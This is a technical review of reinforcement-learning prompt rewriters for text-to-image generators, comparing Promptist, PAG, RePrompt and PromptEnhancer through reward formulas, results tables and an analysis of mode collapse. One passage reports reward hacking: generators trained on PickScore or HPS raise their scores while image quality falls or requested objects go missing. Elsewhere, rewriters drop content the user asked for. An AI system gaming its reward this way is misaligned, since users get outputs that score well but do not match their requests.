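Mo and colleagues took prompts from Lexica and DiffusionDB and, like the Intel team, split them at the first comma. They generated images from both the short and full versions, and kept a prompt for fine-tuning only if the full version raised the aesthetic score without lowering the CLIP score by more than 0.01. This left about 450,000 prompts. Promptist's fine-tuning data had no such filter, so it included keywords that did not improve the image.

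The human-written prompts had no weights or time ranges to imitate. If the researchers labeled every word with the default settings, the model tended to get stuck on them, so they drew the labels at random from values near the defaults.

The model, GPT-2 Medium, then went through PPO with this reward, minus a KL penalty with a weight of 0.02:

reward = min(CLIP − 0.28, 0) + min(PickScore − 18, 0) + aes(y)

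The CLIP score and PickScore compare the new image with the user's short prompt. Either score lowers the reward if it falls below its threshold. Otherwise, the reward depends only on the aesthetic score.

The threshold of 0.28 comes from Promptist, which multiplies the CLIP score by 20. Mo and colleagues' formula, as printed, omits this multiplier. A fall in the CLIP score from 0.28 to 0.25 would lower Promptist's reward by 0.6 points but theirs by only 0.03. The CLIP term therefore has little effect, and their reward relies mostly on PickScore to keep images faithful to the user's request.

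The reported averages suggest that the PickScore term had a real effect. After fine-tuning, the aesthetic score was 6.03 and the reward 4.49, so the penalties came to about 1.5 points. The CLIP term can't subtract more than 0.28 unless the CLIP score is negative, which leaves at least 1.2 points for PickScore. After PPO, the aesthetic score was 6.07 and the reward 4.58. Slightly more than half of the 0.09-point gain in reward came from lower penalties.

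The researchers also tried subtracting the original image's aesthetic score from the reward, as Promptist does. The rewriter's scores fell to about those of the short prompts, and fewer than 10% of its images had a higher PickScore than the originals. It had probably stopped adding words in most cases, which gives identical images when the starting noise is the same. In theory the subtraction is harmless, but training recovered only when they multiplied the aesthetic part of the reward by 5 or 10. Results from a single reward setting therefore deserve some caution.

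#### Results against Promptist

Mo and colleagues tested 1,000 prompts from each of three sources with Stable Diffusion 1.4. The upper half of the table gives the share of prompts for which the new image's PickScore matched or exceeded that of the image from the short prompt. The GPT-2 in the table was not trained on prompts and only continued the text.

| Prompt | Lexica | DiffusionDB | COCO captions |
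|---|---|---|---|
| **PickScore at least as high** | | | |
| GPT-2 | 47.9% | 48.1% | 51.2% |
| Full human-written prompt | 72.5% | 70.5% | not applicable |
| Promptist | 68.4% | 62.3% | 53.4% |
| Prompt Auto-Editing | 73.9% | 64.4% | 53.8% |
| **Aesthetic score** | | | |
| Short prompt | 5.58 | 5.58 | 5.37 |
| GPT-2 | 5.38 | 5.40 | 5.24 |
| Full human-written prompt | 6.07 | 5.84 | not applicable |
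| Promptist | 6.11 | 6.06 | 6.15 |
| Prompt Auto-Editing | 6.12 | 6.07 | 6.09 |

Prompt Auto-Editing beat Promptist by 5.5 percentage points in PickScore on Lexica prompts, which is probably a real difference. With 1,000 prompts, chance alone could easily explain the gaps of 2.1 and 0.4 points on the other two sets. The aesthetic scores are practically equal on Lexica and DiffusionDB, but Promptist's is higher on COCO. Promptist's CLIP score is also 0.01 higher on Lexica and DiffusionDB.

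This is a modest gain for a more complicated method, especially as PickScore was part of Prompt Auto-Editing's reward and not of Promptist's. The weights and time ranges may still help, since the reward was higher during training with them than without, but Mo and colleagues give no test scores for that comparison.

The rewriter gave common style keywords a weight of 0.75 more often than 1.25, and applied them in the second half of the process more often than the first. Mo and colleagues suggest that texture and style words work better late, when the details of the image are forming. However, in their opening example, a red horse on yellow grass looks more natural when "detailed" applies only to the first 15% of the steps.

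#### What "artstation" does to the scores

The words the rewriter added most often included "artstation", "digital painting", "illustration", "highly detailed" and "smooth". Mo and colleagues measured the effect of some of these keywords by adding them one at a time to short Lexica prompts. They kept the starting noise the same, so this is close to a direct test of whether "artstation" raises the aesthetic score.

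| Prompt | Aesthetic score | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|
| Short prompt | 5.58 | 0.28 |
| With "artstation" | 5.83 | 0.26 |
| With "digital painting" | 5.79 | 0.30 |
| With "concept art" | 5.68 | 0.30 |
| With "highly detailed" | 5.64 | 0.29 |
| With "sharp focus" | 5.60 | 0.28 |

One of the five keywords raised the score by 0.25 points, nearly half the gain that either trained rewriter achieved on Lexica prompts. It was also the only one that lowered the CLIP score.

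A rewriter's reward determines whether that trade is worth making. When Promptist's formula is applied to these averages, "artstation" gains 0.25 points for looks but loses 0.40 for relevance, a net loss. "Digital painting" gains 0.21 and loses nothing. Under Mo and colleagues' formula, excluding PickScore, "artstation" loses only 0.02 for relevance and has a net gain. Promptist still used "artstation" regularly, which fits the view that it learned the word by imitating Lexica's users.

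### Preference scores and aesthetic scores compared

Unlike the aesthetic score, PickScore depends on the request, so it can fall when an image omits something requested. The two scores can disagree, as the results above show. On COCO captions, Promptist and Prompt Auto-Editing raised the aesthetic score by more than 0.7 points, but their images matched or beat the originals on PickScore only slightly more than half the time, hardly better than GPT-2's undirected continuations. On DiffusionDB, the human-written prompts had a lower aesthetic score than both rewriters but did clearly better on PickScore.

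In their best-of-100 experiment, Kirstain and colleagues varied each request with 20 prompt templates, most of which added words such as "award-winning" and "highly detailed". PickScore and the aesthetic predictor each selected an image, and human judges preferred PickScore's selection 85.1% of the time. PickScore's selection also matched the text better in 90.5% of cases, as measured by a version of CLIP. A reward for a prompt rewriter similarly compares images made from different wordings of one request, so these results are good evidence that PickScore is the better reward of the two.

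In the same experiment, judges preferred PickScore's choice to an image from the plain prompt 71.4% of the time, and to an image from a randomly chosen keyword template 82.0% of the time. The typical template therefore probably made the picture worse, at least with Dreamlike Photoreal 2.0, the generator in this test.

PickScore is still a model's prediction of what people like, and training can exploit it too. Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, used it as the only reward for training the image generator FLUX.2-dev. The PickScore kept rising, but image quality soon leveled off and then fell. Even the best version from that run was not clearly better than the original generator. One AI judge preferred it in 46% of comparisons, and another in 52%. Ban and colleagues say that preference models mostly fail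 to detect when requested objects are missing, because missing objects have little influence on the votes used to train the models.

HPSv2 has similar problems. In *Pref-GRPO* (2025), a generator trained on it began producing badly over-saturated images around step 160, while the score kept rising. In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Hong, Kao and colleagues found that training on HPS also raised the aesthetic score but made the images match their prompts less well.

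Hong and colleagues also collected 202 pairs of images in which only one image had an obvious flaw, such as a distorted object. ImageReward scored the other image higher in about two-thirds of the pairs, HPS in 53%, and the aesthetic predictor in only 42%.

These experiments trained the generator itself. A rewriter has less room to exploit a scorer, because it can only select among images that a fixed generator would produce from some prompt. But if PickScore rates a pretty image with a missing detail above a plainer, complete one, training on PickScore will still favor the wording that loses the detail.

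## How much reinforcement learning adds to a fixed list of keywords

Promptist and BeautifulPrompt added nearly the same keywords to a prompt about a wet roof and a prompt about an astronaut on a horse. A short program could append such a list to every prompt without any training. A trained rewriter has to beat this fixed-suffix baseline to show that choosing words for each request is worth the effort.

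### Where the keywords came from

The rewriters did not discover their keywords. Promptist learned them from Lexica's prompts during fine-tuning.

Most of BeautifulPrompt's pairs began with a ChatGPT summary that left out the style keywords, so the rewriter learned to put them back. Cao and colleagues also had ChatGPT improve some weak prompts by adding a few words from a list that included "8k", "trending on artstation" and "unreal engine". Only a small share of the pairs were made this way, so most of the keywords came from DiffusionDB's users. McCormack and colleagues report that "highly detailed" was the most frequent phrase in those users' prompts, and that "digital painting" and "8 k" were also in the top ten.

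Promptist even reproduced small quirks. Some of its rewrites contain "8 k" with a space, as DiffusionDB's prompts do, although the space is unlikely to improve a picture. *Text-to-Image Prompt Optimization for Unseen Rewards* (Kim, Cha and colleagues, 2025) shows Promptist's rewrite of "A car drives on a road", which includes the words "by greg rutkowski and thomas kinkade, Trending on artstation". The default lighthouse prompt in Disco Diffusion ended with the same words, including the capital T. The phrase probably spread from that prompt to Disco Diffusion's users, then to Lexica and then to Promptist.

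Reinforcement learning changed which keywords the model used most. In *Learning to Sample Effective and Diverse Prompts for Text-to-Image Generation*, Yun, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained versions of Promptist on other rewards and compared their rewrites of "A kitchen counter filled with lots of dishes". The original, trained on aesthetics and relevance, added "intricate", "elegant" and "highly detailed". The version trained on ImageReward added "by Greg Rutkowski and James Gurney", and the one trained on HPSv2 added "digital painting, artstation, concept art". Stable Diffusion users already wrote all of these phrases, so the reward seems to have mostly selected among keywords the model had learned in fine-tuning.

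### Six groups of popular tags

In an appendix, Hao and colleagues compared Promptist with fixed keywords. They took the 15 most frequent tags in human-written prompts and combined them at random into six groups of three. The table shows the average reward on COCO captions, calculated as in training but without the KL penalty.

| Added to the caption | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Nothing | −0.38 |
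| artstation, highly detailed, elegant | −0.24 |
| 8 k, trending on artstation, concept art | −0.29 |
| digital painting, intricate, fantasy | −0.20 |
| illustration, smooth, octane render | −0.33 |
| digital art, 8k, intricate | −0.32 |
| highly detailed, elegant, smooth | −0.41 |
| Rewrite after fine-tuning only | −0.10 |
| Promptist's rewrite | 0.10 |

The best group of tags raised the reward by 0.18, compared with 0.28 for fine-tuning alone and 0.48 for Promptist. One group did worse than adding nothing. The group that did best on COCO also did well on Lexica prompts but poorly on DiffusionDB. Hao and colleagues conclude that a handful of common tags is not a practical substitute for a rewriter.

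These groups were weak baselines, though. Each had only three keywords, while Promptist added nine to the wet roof prompt, and the best set in Pavlichenko and Ustalov's search had 13. Hao and colleagues also chose the keywords by popularity, without checking which ones helped. Only the three worst groups contain neither "artstation" nor "digital painting", the two keywords that raised the aesthetic score most when Mo and colleagues tested five individually, so running that test first would have led to a better list.

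### Promptist's own favorite endings

Yun and colleagues built a stronger baseline from the suffixes that Promptist wrote most often, such as "by greg rutkowski, digital art, realistic painting, fantasy, very detailed, trending on artstation". They appended these suffixes to prompts from Lexica, DiffusionDB and COCO, and to very short prompts written by ChatGPT, such as "A boat sails on a lake". The rewards again use Promptist's formula, but the scoring method differs from the earlier test, so the two tables are not directly comparable.

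| Prompt | Lexica | DiffusionDB | COCO | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User prompt | −0.16 | −0.22 | −0.35 | −0.42 |
| Fine-tuning only | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.76 |
| Promptist | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.65 | 0.76 |
| Promptist's frequent suffixes | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.82 |

The suffixes beat Promptist by 0.10 on COCO and 0.06 on the short prompts, but lost by 0.04 on Lexica and 0.07 on DiffusionDB. Most of these scores varied by 0.02 or 0.03 between runs, so the COCO result is clear, but the Lexica gap could be due to chance. The suffixes also beat the fine-tuned model on all four sets.

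On plain captions, adding Promptist's most common endings to every caption worked better than letting Promptist choose endings for each one. *On Discrete Prompt Optimization for Diffusion Models*, a 2024 paper on a competing method, criticizes Promptist for adding aesthetic modifiers unrelated to the meaning of the request. If that paper is right, a program loses little by ignoring the request when it picks modifiers, which would make the result less surprising.

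The suffixes also transferred well to other generators. Yun and colleagues took each method's rewrites of the short prompts, produced for Stable Diffusion 1.4, and used them with four other models, including SSD-1B, a compressed version of Stable Diffusion XL.

| Prompt | SD 1.5 | SSD-1B | SDXL-Turbo | SD 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 0.78 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.77 |
| Promptist | 0.80 | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.73 |
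| Promptist's frequent suffixes | 0.85 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.76 |

The suffixes scored 0.03 to 0.08 higher than Promptist on every generator. Promptist also scored below the fine-tuned model on every generator except Stable Diffusion 1.5, which is closely related to the one it trained with. Reinforcement learning seems to have made it slightly worse on the others. Each gap is only about one or two times the variation between runs, and all four columns use the same short prompts, so the evidence is suggestive at best.

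### Why the two tests disagree

Promptist easily beat fixed keywords in 2022 but lost to them on half the prompt sets in 2025. One reason is that Hao and colleagues used popular tags as keywords, while Yun and colleagues used endings that reinforcement learning had already selected for the same reward. The later result therefore suggests that much of what Promptist learned fits into a few lines of text, not that the training was useless. Neither team tried the 13-keyword set from 2022, which would have been a strong list made without reinforcement learning.

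The other reason is the scoring method. In the 2025 test, each rewriter produced 16 candidates per prompt by beam search, Stable Diffusion made three images from each candidate, and only the highest-scoring candidate counted. On COCO captions, Promptist averaged 0.10 in the 2022 test and 0.65 in the 2025 test. The plain captions scored almost the same in both tests, −0.38 and −0.35, apparently because each caption got only one try. The 2025 table therefore exaggerates the large gains over the user prompt.

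Part of the increase from taking the best of 16 is luck. Suppose random starting noise makes the average score of three images vary with a standard deviation of 0.3. The highest of 16 draws from a normal distribution is, on average, about 1.77 standard deviations above the mean. The best of 16 copies of the same prompt, each with fresh noise, would therefore score about 0.53 above the mean on average. That would explain nearly all of the difference between 0.10 and 0.65.

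More varied candidates have a wider spread of scores, which raises the maximum more. This favors the suffix baseline, which used several different endings and produced more varied prompts than Promptist on all four sets. It may have won on COCO because of this variety, even if its average prompt was no better.

A fairer test would compare Promptist's single rewrite with its single most common suffix and average the scores over many images. Neither paper reports such a test. The 2022 scoring is more realistic for a service that sends one rewrite straight to the generator. Taking the best of 16 is realistic only if the service makes and scores all 48 images, or lets the user choose from many.

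### Mode collapse

Yun and colleagues call Promptist's repetitive endings mode collapse, in which a trained rewriter tends to give nearly the same output for every input. To measure variety, they used a small language model to turn the 16 candidate rewrites of each prompt into vectors, then averaged the cosine distance between pairs, so identical candidates would score zero. This score doesn't directly measure how often different prompts get the same ending, although that problem tends to occur alongside low variety among rewrites of a single prompt.

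After fine-tuning, the average distance between candidates ranged from 0.11 to 0.19, depending on the prompt set. After reinforcement learning it ranged from 0.07 to 0.12, a drop of roughly a quarter to a third. Reinforcement learning therefore worsened an existing lack of variety, since the fine-tuned model's candidates were already quite similar.

Reinforcement learning narrows a model's output because success feeds on itself. In the simplest case, where the model has one adjustable number for each possible ending, the average push on ending y in each update is

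push = π(y) · (r(y) − average reward)

Reinforcement learning strengthens an ending more when the model already writes it often. If two endings are equally good but the model writes one 30% of the time and the other 3%, training reinforces the first ten times as much. The first then becomes more common and is reinforced even more in the next round, while the second is rarely tried and so rarely rewarded.

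A rewriter that adds the same ending to every prompt, a failure called mode collapse, is not much use to a user who wants several options. Mode collapse also magnifies the scorer's mistakes, because if the aesthetic predictor overrates that ending, the mistake affects every picture.

### PAG

Yun and colleagues attribute the problem to maximizing the reward, which concentrates the model on a narrow set of high-scoring prompts. Their alternative, Prompt Adaptation with GFlowNets (PAG), trains the rewriter to produce good prompts often and slightly worse ones less often. The probability of each rewrite should be proportional to

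R(x, y) = p_ref(y|x) · exp( r(x, y) / β )

Here p_ref is the fine-tuned model, r is Promptist's reward without the KL penalty, and β is 0.05. Suppose two rewrites are equally likely under the fine-tuned model and earn rewards of 0.80 and 0.75. The odds between them are

exp(0.80 / 0.05) / exp(0.75 / 0.05) = exp(16 − 15) ≈ 2.7

If these were the only two options, PAG should write the better one 73% of the time, whereas a model that only maximized the reward would always write it.

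A GFlowNet, or generative flow network, is a model trained to sample in this way. A second network assigns a positive number F, called the flow, to each unfinished prompt. Training tries to make this equation hold at every token:

F(prompt so far) · π(next token) = F(prompt with that token added)

For a finished prompt, F equals R. Multiplying the equations for all the tokens in a prompt cancels the intermediate flows and leaves π(y|x) = R(x, y) / F(start). Since F(start) is the same for every rewrite of x, the probability of each rewrite is proportional to R. The training loss is the squared difference between the logarithms of the two sides.

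An ordinary GFlowNet collapsed too. Its candidates had an average distance of 0.09 to 0.13, close to Promptist's, although its loss was meant to preserve variety. Yun and colleagues found that more and more neurons in the flow model became dormant during training, meaning that their activity was very low compared with the rest of their layer. They also thought the model struggled to work out which tokens had earned the reward, because the reward arrived only at the end. They made three changes:

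- Flow reactivation resets the last layer of the flow network every 2,000 steps. The rewriter itself keeps its weights.
- Prioritized replay takes about half of the training examples from a store of up to 5,000 earlier rewrites and favors those with high rewards. This helps the model recover good prompts after a reset.
- The stepwise reward gives feedback after every token. The program can calculate p_ref for an unfinished prompt by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens, so only the image scores have to wait until the end.

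Training took about 24 hours on four A100 GPUs. Yun and colleagues removed one change at a time, and the next table shows the results.

| Version | COCO reward | COCO variety | ChatGPT reward | ChatGPT variety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full PAG | 0.88 | 0.32 | 0.88 | 0.32 |
| No flow reactivation | 0.70 | 0.27 | 0.81 | 0.31 |
| No prioritized replay | 0.30 | 0.22 | 0.72 | 0.23 |
| No stepwise reward | 0.56 | 0.16 | 0.81 | 0.18 |

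The stepwise reward mattered most for variety, and replay for the reward. Removing flow reactivation barely reduced variety, especially on the short prompts. Dormant neurons therefore don't look like the main cause of the collapse, though they may have hurt the reward.

### Was reward maximization the cause?

The contrast between maximizing a reward and sampling in proportion to it leaves out Promptist's KL penalty. Once a rewriter has maximized the penalized reward, shifting a little probability from one rewrite to another can't raise the total. That requires r(y) − β · log( π(y) / p_ref(y) ) to equal the same constant for every rewrite. Solving for π(y) gives

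π(y) ∝ p_ref(y) · exp( r(y) / β )

This is PAG's target, which Yun and colleagues introduce as the best solution to the penalized objective. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) contains the full derivation. Korbak and Perez (2022) had already pointed out in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that maximizing the reward alone collapses a language model, but adding the penalty turns the task into approximating a whole distribution.

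Promptist's target gave higher-reward rewrites a smaller advantage than PAG's did. Its β was 0.2, so two rewrites with rewards of 0.80 and 0.75 have odds of exp(0.25), or about 1.3 to 1, compared with 2.7 to 1 for PAG. An ideally trained Promptist would have written them almost equally often.

The ideal solution can still be repetitive. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, work out the odds between any two outputs:

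log odds = log( p_ref(y₁) / p_ref(y₂) ) + ( r(y₁) − r(y₂) ) / β

If β is very small, even a slight difference in reward strongly favors the output with the higher reward. At β = 0.001, reportedly a common value, a gap of 0.1 makes the better output more than 10⁴³ times as likely. Promptist avoided this problem with a β of 0.2. The best and worst tag groups on COCO differed in reward by 0.21, which gives odds of only about 2.9 to 1 at that β.

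The other cause of a repetitive solution is a repetitive starting model. If two endings earn the same reward, the optimal solution keeps the odds between them that fine-tuning produced, whatever the value of β. If the fine-tuned model writes one ending ten times as often as another that is equally good, the optimal model after reinforcement learning will do the same. Some of Promptist's repetition therefore came from Lexica, and the penalty helped preserve it.

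Decoding adds to the effect, because beam search can consistently select wording that is only slightly more probable than the alternatives. But decoding can't explain the difference between the two rewriters, because Yun and colleagues used beam search for PAG as well, and PAG's candidates still had an average distance of about 0.32.

That leaves the training itself, and the HPSv2 version of Promptist provides the best evidence. HPSv2 scores differ very little between images. In this test the fine-tuned model scored 0.01, Promptist −0.05 and PAG 0.02. If Yun and colleagues used these scores without rescaling, as the size of the numbers suggests, even a gap of 0.06 between two prompts would change the ideal rewriter's odds of choosing one over the other by a factor of only about 1.35 at β = 0.2. The ideal rewriter would therefore be almost as varied as the fine-tuned model. The trained Promptist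 was far from this ideal. Its average distance fell from 0.14 to 0.03, and its score fell too.

Something similar happens in much simpler models. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports experiments with eight random starting models that choose each token based only on the previous one. Under KL-penalized training, nearly all outputs became valid, but their variety collapsed. Models of this type could have come much closer to the intended distribution, but they are too simple to match it exactly, so GPT-2 may behave differently.

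*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) takes a position closer to that of Yun and colleagues. It attributes the pressure toward collapse to maximizing average reward, and argues that the penalty counteracting this pressure needs careful tuning. This describes the self-reinforcing updates fairly, but it doesn't make PAG's goal different from Promptist's, and the ordinary GFlowNet's collapse shows that changing the loss was not enough. PAG also performed about as well with β = 0.2, Promptist's setting, as with 0.05. Its success seems to come mostly from better training toward the same kind of target.

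### Does more variety help?

PAG earned higher rewards than both Promptist and the fixed suffixes on every prompt set:

| Prompt | Lexica | DiffusionDB | COCO | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promptist | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.65 | 0.76 |
| Promptist's frequent suffixes | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.82 |
| PAG | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.88 |

PAG also led on all four of the other generators, most clearly on Stable Diffusion 3, where it scored 0.95 and the suffixes scored 0.76. But these are best-of-16 scores, which directly reward variety, so PAG could have won even with the same average as Promptist. On the short prompts, it led a few pasted suffixes by only 0.06.

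PAG's prompts were about three to five times as varied as Promptist's, but its images were only slightly more varied. Yun and colleagues measured the average distance between images using features from InceptionV3, an image recognition network. The distance was 0.21 for PAG and 0.19 for Promptist on COCO, and 0.20 and 0.17 on the short prompts. A network built to recognize objects may overlook differences in style, so these figures could understate how much more varied PAG's images were.

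Kim and colleagues later tested the released versions of both rewriters with SDXL-Turbo. They also took the best of 16 candidates, but chose it with one set of noise samples and scored it on ten new ones, so a candidate that won by luck would lose its advantage. They used four scores that neither released rewriter had trained on. LLMGrader is an overall grade out of 100 from a language model that can read images, and ViPer predicts whether a particular user will like a picture.

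| Score | User prompt | Promptist | PAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageReward | 0.813 | 1.092 | 1.018 |
| DSG | 0.475 | 0.552 | 0.508 |
| LLMGrader | 86.0 | 91.9 | 91.8 |
| ViPer | 0.497 | 0.533 | 0.567 |

Promptist did better on ImageReward and DSG, PAG did better on ViPer, and they practically tied on LLMGrader. PAG may be better at raising the reward it trained on, but it didn't consistently do better on other measures of quality.

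Some of PAG's variety came from changing what the user asked for. Kim and colleagues used a language model to compare each chosen rewrite with the original prompt. By this measure, on 64 difficult prompts from the DSG test, PAG removed or contradicted a requested object or other part of the scene in 37.5% of cases, compared with 15.6% for Promptist. For attributes such as color, the figures were 35.9% and 14.1%. Both rewriters made far fewer such changes to the short ChatGPT prompts, which contain fewer details. A fixed suffix leaves the user's words intact, but its keywords can still make the image less faithful to them.

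## The move from aesthetic to accuracy rewards, 2025 to 2026

In 2025 and 2026, researchers increasingly trained rewriters to make pictures more accurate rather than prettier, partly because style keywords do less for newer generators. Promptist raised the aesthetic score by 0.79 points with Stable Diffusion 1.4. When Tang and colleagues reran Promptist on BeautifulPrompt's test prompts, the score rose only from 6.11 to 6.26 with Stable Diffusion 3.5 and stayed at 6.13 with FLUX.2-klein.

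Newer generators can also interpret prompts written in full sentences. Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX use a much larger text encoder, T5, alongside CLIP's, so a rewriter can describe a scene instead of listing keywords.

These generators still make many content errors, and the aesthetic predictor can't detect them. *RePrompt* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested FLUX.1-dev on GenEval, a benchmark of short prompts such as "a photo of four donuts". An object detector checks whether each image matches its prompt. FLUX drew a single requested object in 99% of cases and the right number of objects in 75%. It gave two objects their correct colors in 45% of cases and positioned one object correctly relative to another in only 18%.

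### RePrompt

Wu and colleagues, at Microsoft and Xiamen University, trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open language model from Alibaba, to reason about the scene before rewriting the prompt. The reasoning helps with requests that make little sense at first, such as a dog above a cow. In that case, the model put the dog in the air and specified "a high angle shot". Only the finished prompt goes to the image generator.

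The reward has four parts:

reward = 0.5 · ImageReward + 0.5 · judge + format + length

The judge, OpenAI's image-reading model GPT-4V, scores how well the picture matches the request and how good it looks, so the reward still depends partly on aesthetics. The format term is 1 if the reasoning and the prompt are in the right layout and −1 if not. The length term is 1 for prompts of 15 to 77 tokens and −1 for others. Under GRPO, these two terms stop affecting training once every rewrite in a group follows both rules.

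Reinforcement learning used three passes over 1,000 prompts, with four rewrites of each prompt per pass. This required about 12,000 images, compared with 9.2 million for Promptist. The whole process took six hours on eight A100 GPUs.

The table gives GenEval accuracy with FLUX.1-dev. The overall score is the plain average of the six categories.

| Rewriter | One object | Two objects | Counting | Colors | Position | Attribute binding | Overall |
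|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.18 | 0.45 | 0.66 |
| GPT-4, untrained for this | 0.99 | 0.79 | 0.68 | 0.84 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.72 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, untrained for this | 0.99 | 0.84 | 0.63 | 0.81 | 0.35 | 0.48 | 0.68 |
| Fine-tuning only | 0.99 | 0.83 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 0.43 | 0.44 | 0.69 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 0.98 | 0.83 | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.41 | 0.53 | 0.72 |
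| Both (RePrompt) | 0.98 | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.85 | 0.62 | 0.49 | 0.76 |

RePrompt raised the overall score by 0.10, and position accounts for more than two-thirds of that gain. Even untrained rewriting helps with position, probably because any fuller description has to include where things are.

Counting, by contrast, got worse with all four untrained rewriters that Wu and colleagues tried. FLUX scored 0.75 with no rewriter and from 0.56 to 0.68 with these four, perhaps because the added description gave it more things to draw. With RePrompt it scored 0.77, which the researchers present as a 22% improvement over untrained Qwen. Most of that gain recovered accuracy that untrained rewriting had lost.

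Compared with the untrained model, fine-tuning alone added 0.01 to the overall score, reinforcement learning alone added 0.04, and the two together added 0.08. Fine-tuning contributed little by itself but made reinforcement learning more effective, whereas in Promptist it accounted for more than half of the improvement.

The reasoning step also mattered. In a version without fine-tuning, reinforcement learning reached 0.72 with reasoning and 0.68 without it, the same as the untrained model. Wu and colleagues also offer a proof that reasoning makes the reward less variable, which would make training more efficient. The proof uses a standard identity:

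total variance = average variance within a reasoning trace + variance between traces

It then drops the last term. Each of the four rewrites in a GRPO group has its own reasoning, so training still includes the variation between traces. The experiment is the better evidence for using reasoning.

Using both image scores was slightly better than using one. ImageReward alone gave 0.70 and the GPT-4V judge alone gave 0.69, again without fine-tuning.

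The GenEval results probably overstate RePrompt's performance, because its training prompts follow GenEval's templates. Wu and colleagues filled six of these templates with 288 everyday objects listed by GPT-4. They removed any prompts that overlapped with the benchmark, but the rewriter still trained on thousands of sentences with the same structure as the test prompts.

RePrompt improved FLUX's scores less on T2I-CompBench than on GenEval. T2I-CompBench is a fairer test, with longer and more varied prompts. FLUX's six scores on it average 0.513 with the user prompts, 0.503 with untrained rewriting and 0.547 with RePrompt. The largest gain was again in spatial relations, from 0.249 to 0.330.

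RePrompt also helped generators that it hadn't trained with. On GenEval, Stable Diffusion 3 rose from 0.69 to 0.75, and PixArt-Σ, a smaller generator, rose from 0.54 to 0.62. RePrompt adds about 10 seconds to the 20 that FLUX takes to make an image.

### PromptEnhancer's 24 kinds of error

ImageReward and GPT-4V each judge the picture as a whole. *PromptEnhancer* (Wang, Xing and colleagues, 2025), from the Chinese technology company Tencent, introduced a more specific reward model called AlignEvaluator. The team listed 24 requirements that generators often fail to meet, such as negation, counting, facial expression and the position of written text. They trained AlignEvaluator on images with a separate score for each requirement. During reinforcement learning, it combines its assessments into a single number.

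The 24 requirements do not include beauty. The closest are artistic style (whether the picture has the style the user asked for) and four kinds of action for which the model also checks that bodies and objects are structurally sound.

To make fine-tuning examples, the team started with 3.26 million images and used a captioning model to write short descriptions that imitated user prompts. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the reasoning and several rewrites for each. Gemini then filtered a million of these examples down to 611,921, discarding rewrites that changed the meaning or lost information. Finally, Tencent's own generator made images from the candidate rewrites, and professional annotators picked the rewrite with the best image. This left 485,119 examples, more than Promptist's 360,000, and each was checked much more thoroughly.

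Reinforcement learning used about 50,000 more prompts, with eight rewrites of each. The rewriter has 7 billion parameters, and the generator was HunyuanImage 2.1. The KL penalty had a weight of 0.001, compared with 0.2 for Promptist, so it had very little effect.

The team tested the system on 6,687 new prompts in English and Chinese. The table shows the percentage-point change in accuracy for the requirements with the largest gains and for those with little or no gain.

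| Requirement | Example | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity in shape | A lake shaped like a guitar | +17.3 |
| Impossible scenes | A girl hanging from a giant dandelion | +17.2 |
| Counting | Four dogs | +15.0 |
| Pronouns | A ball breaks a table "because it was made of metal" | +13.9 |
| Facial expression | A contemptuous look | +12.0 |
| Separate attributes for each person or thing | A man in blue and a woman in yellow | +11.3 |
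| Artistic style | Horses in Chinese ink wash | +0.9 |
| Size | Two large spheres | 0.0 |
| Physical contact | A boxer hitting a punching bag | 0.0 |
| Text layout | A title at the bottom of a poster | −0.7 |
| Interaction without contact | Einstein looking at Hawking | −0.9 |

The gains are largest where a language model can resolve a difficulty in the prompt before the image is generated. The model can work out that "it" refers to the ball and write "a metal ball", so the generator doesn't have to interpret the pronoun. It can also describe how a lake might resemble a guitar. Counting improved by 15 points, whereas untrained rewriting caused losses on GenEval. The two declines are under one point and may be noise.

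Wang, Xing and colleagues report an average gain of 5.1 points. They also report that 15 requirements improved by more than 5 points. With the figures above, that would make the simple average over the 24 requirements at least 5.4. The 5.1 may be a weighted average that gives common requirements more weight than rare ones.

The test uses the same 24 categories as the reward, so it measures exactly what the team trained for. Some of the gain must come from imitating Gemini's rewrites, but the test compares the finished rewriter with no rewriter, so it doesn't separate that gain from the effect of reinforcement learning.

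### A model that scores its own images

Other teams replaced or supplemented the older scorers with vision-language models, which are language models that also process images, but kept beauty in the reward. In *Self-Rewarding Large Vision-Language Models for Optimizing Prompts in Text-to-Image Generation* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), the open vision-language model VILA-1.5-8B both rewrites the prompt and grades the resulting picture.

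To give the model examples of both tasks, the team first fine-tuned it on 104,487 of BeautifulPrompt's pairs and about 32,000 image evaluations written by a larger version of VILA. They kept an evaluation only if its verdict agreed with known ratings or human choices.

In each round of training, the model writes eight rewrites of a prompt, and Stable Diffusion 1.5 draws them. The model grades each picture for aesthetics, for how much people would like it and for relevance. It does this three times to reduce randomness, and the training program adds the average grades together. The rewrites with the highest and lowest totals become a winner and a loser for DPO (direct preference optimization), a method that learns from such pairs without a separate value model:

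loss = −log σ( β · [ log( π(y_w|x) / π₀(y_w|x) ) − log( π(y_l|x) / π₀(y_l|x) ) ] )

Here y_w is the winner, y_l is the loser, π₀ is the starting model, β is 0.1, and σ is the function that turns a score difference into a probability, as in the preference models. The loss falls as the winner becomes more likely and the loser less likely, compared with the starting model. The team ran two rounds, with 10,000 and 20,000 prompts. The model also learned from pairs of its own evaluations, which was supposed to make it a better judge.

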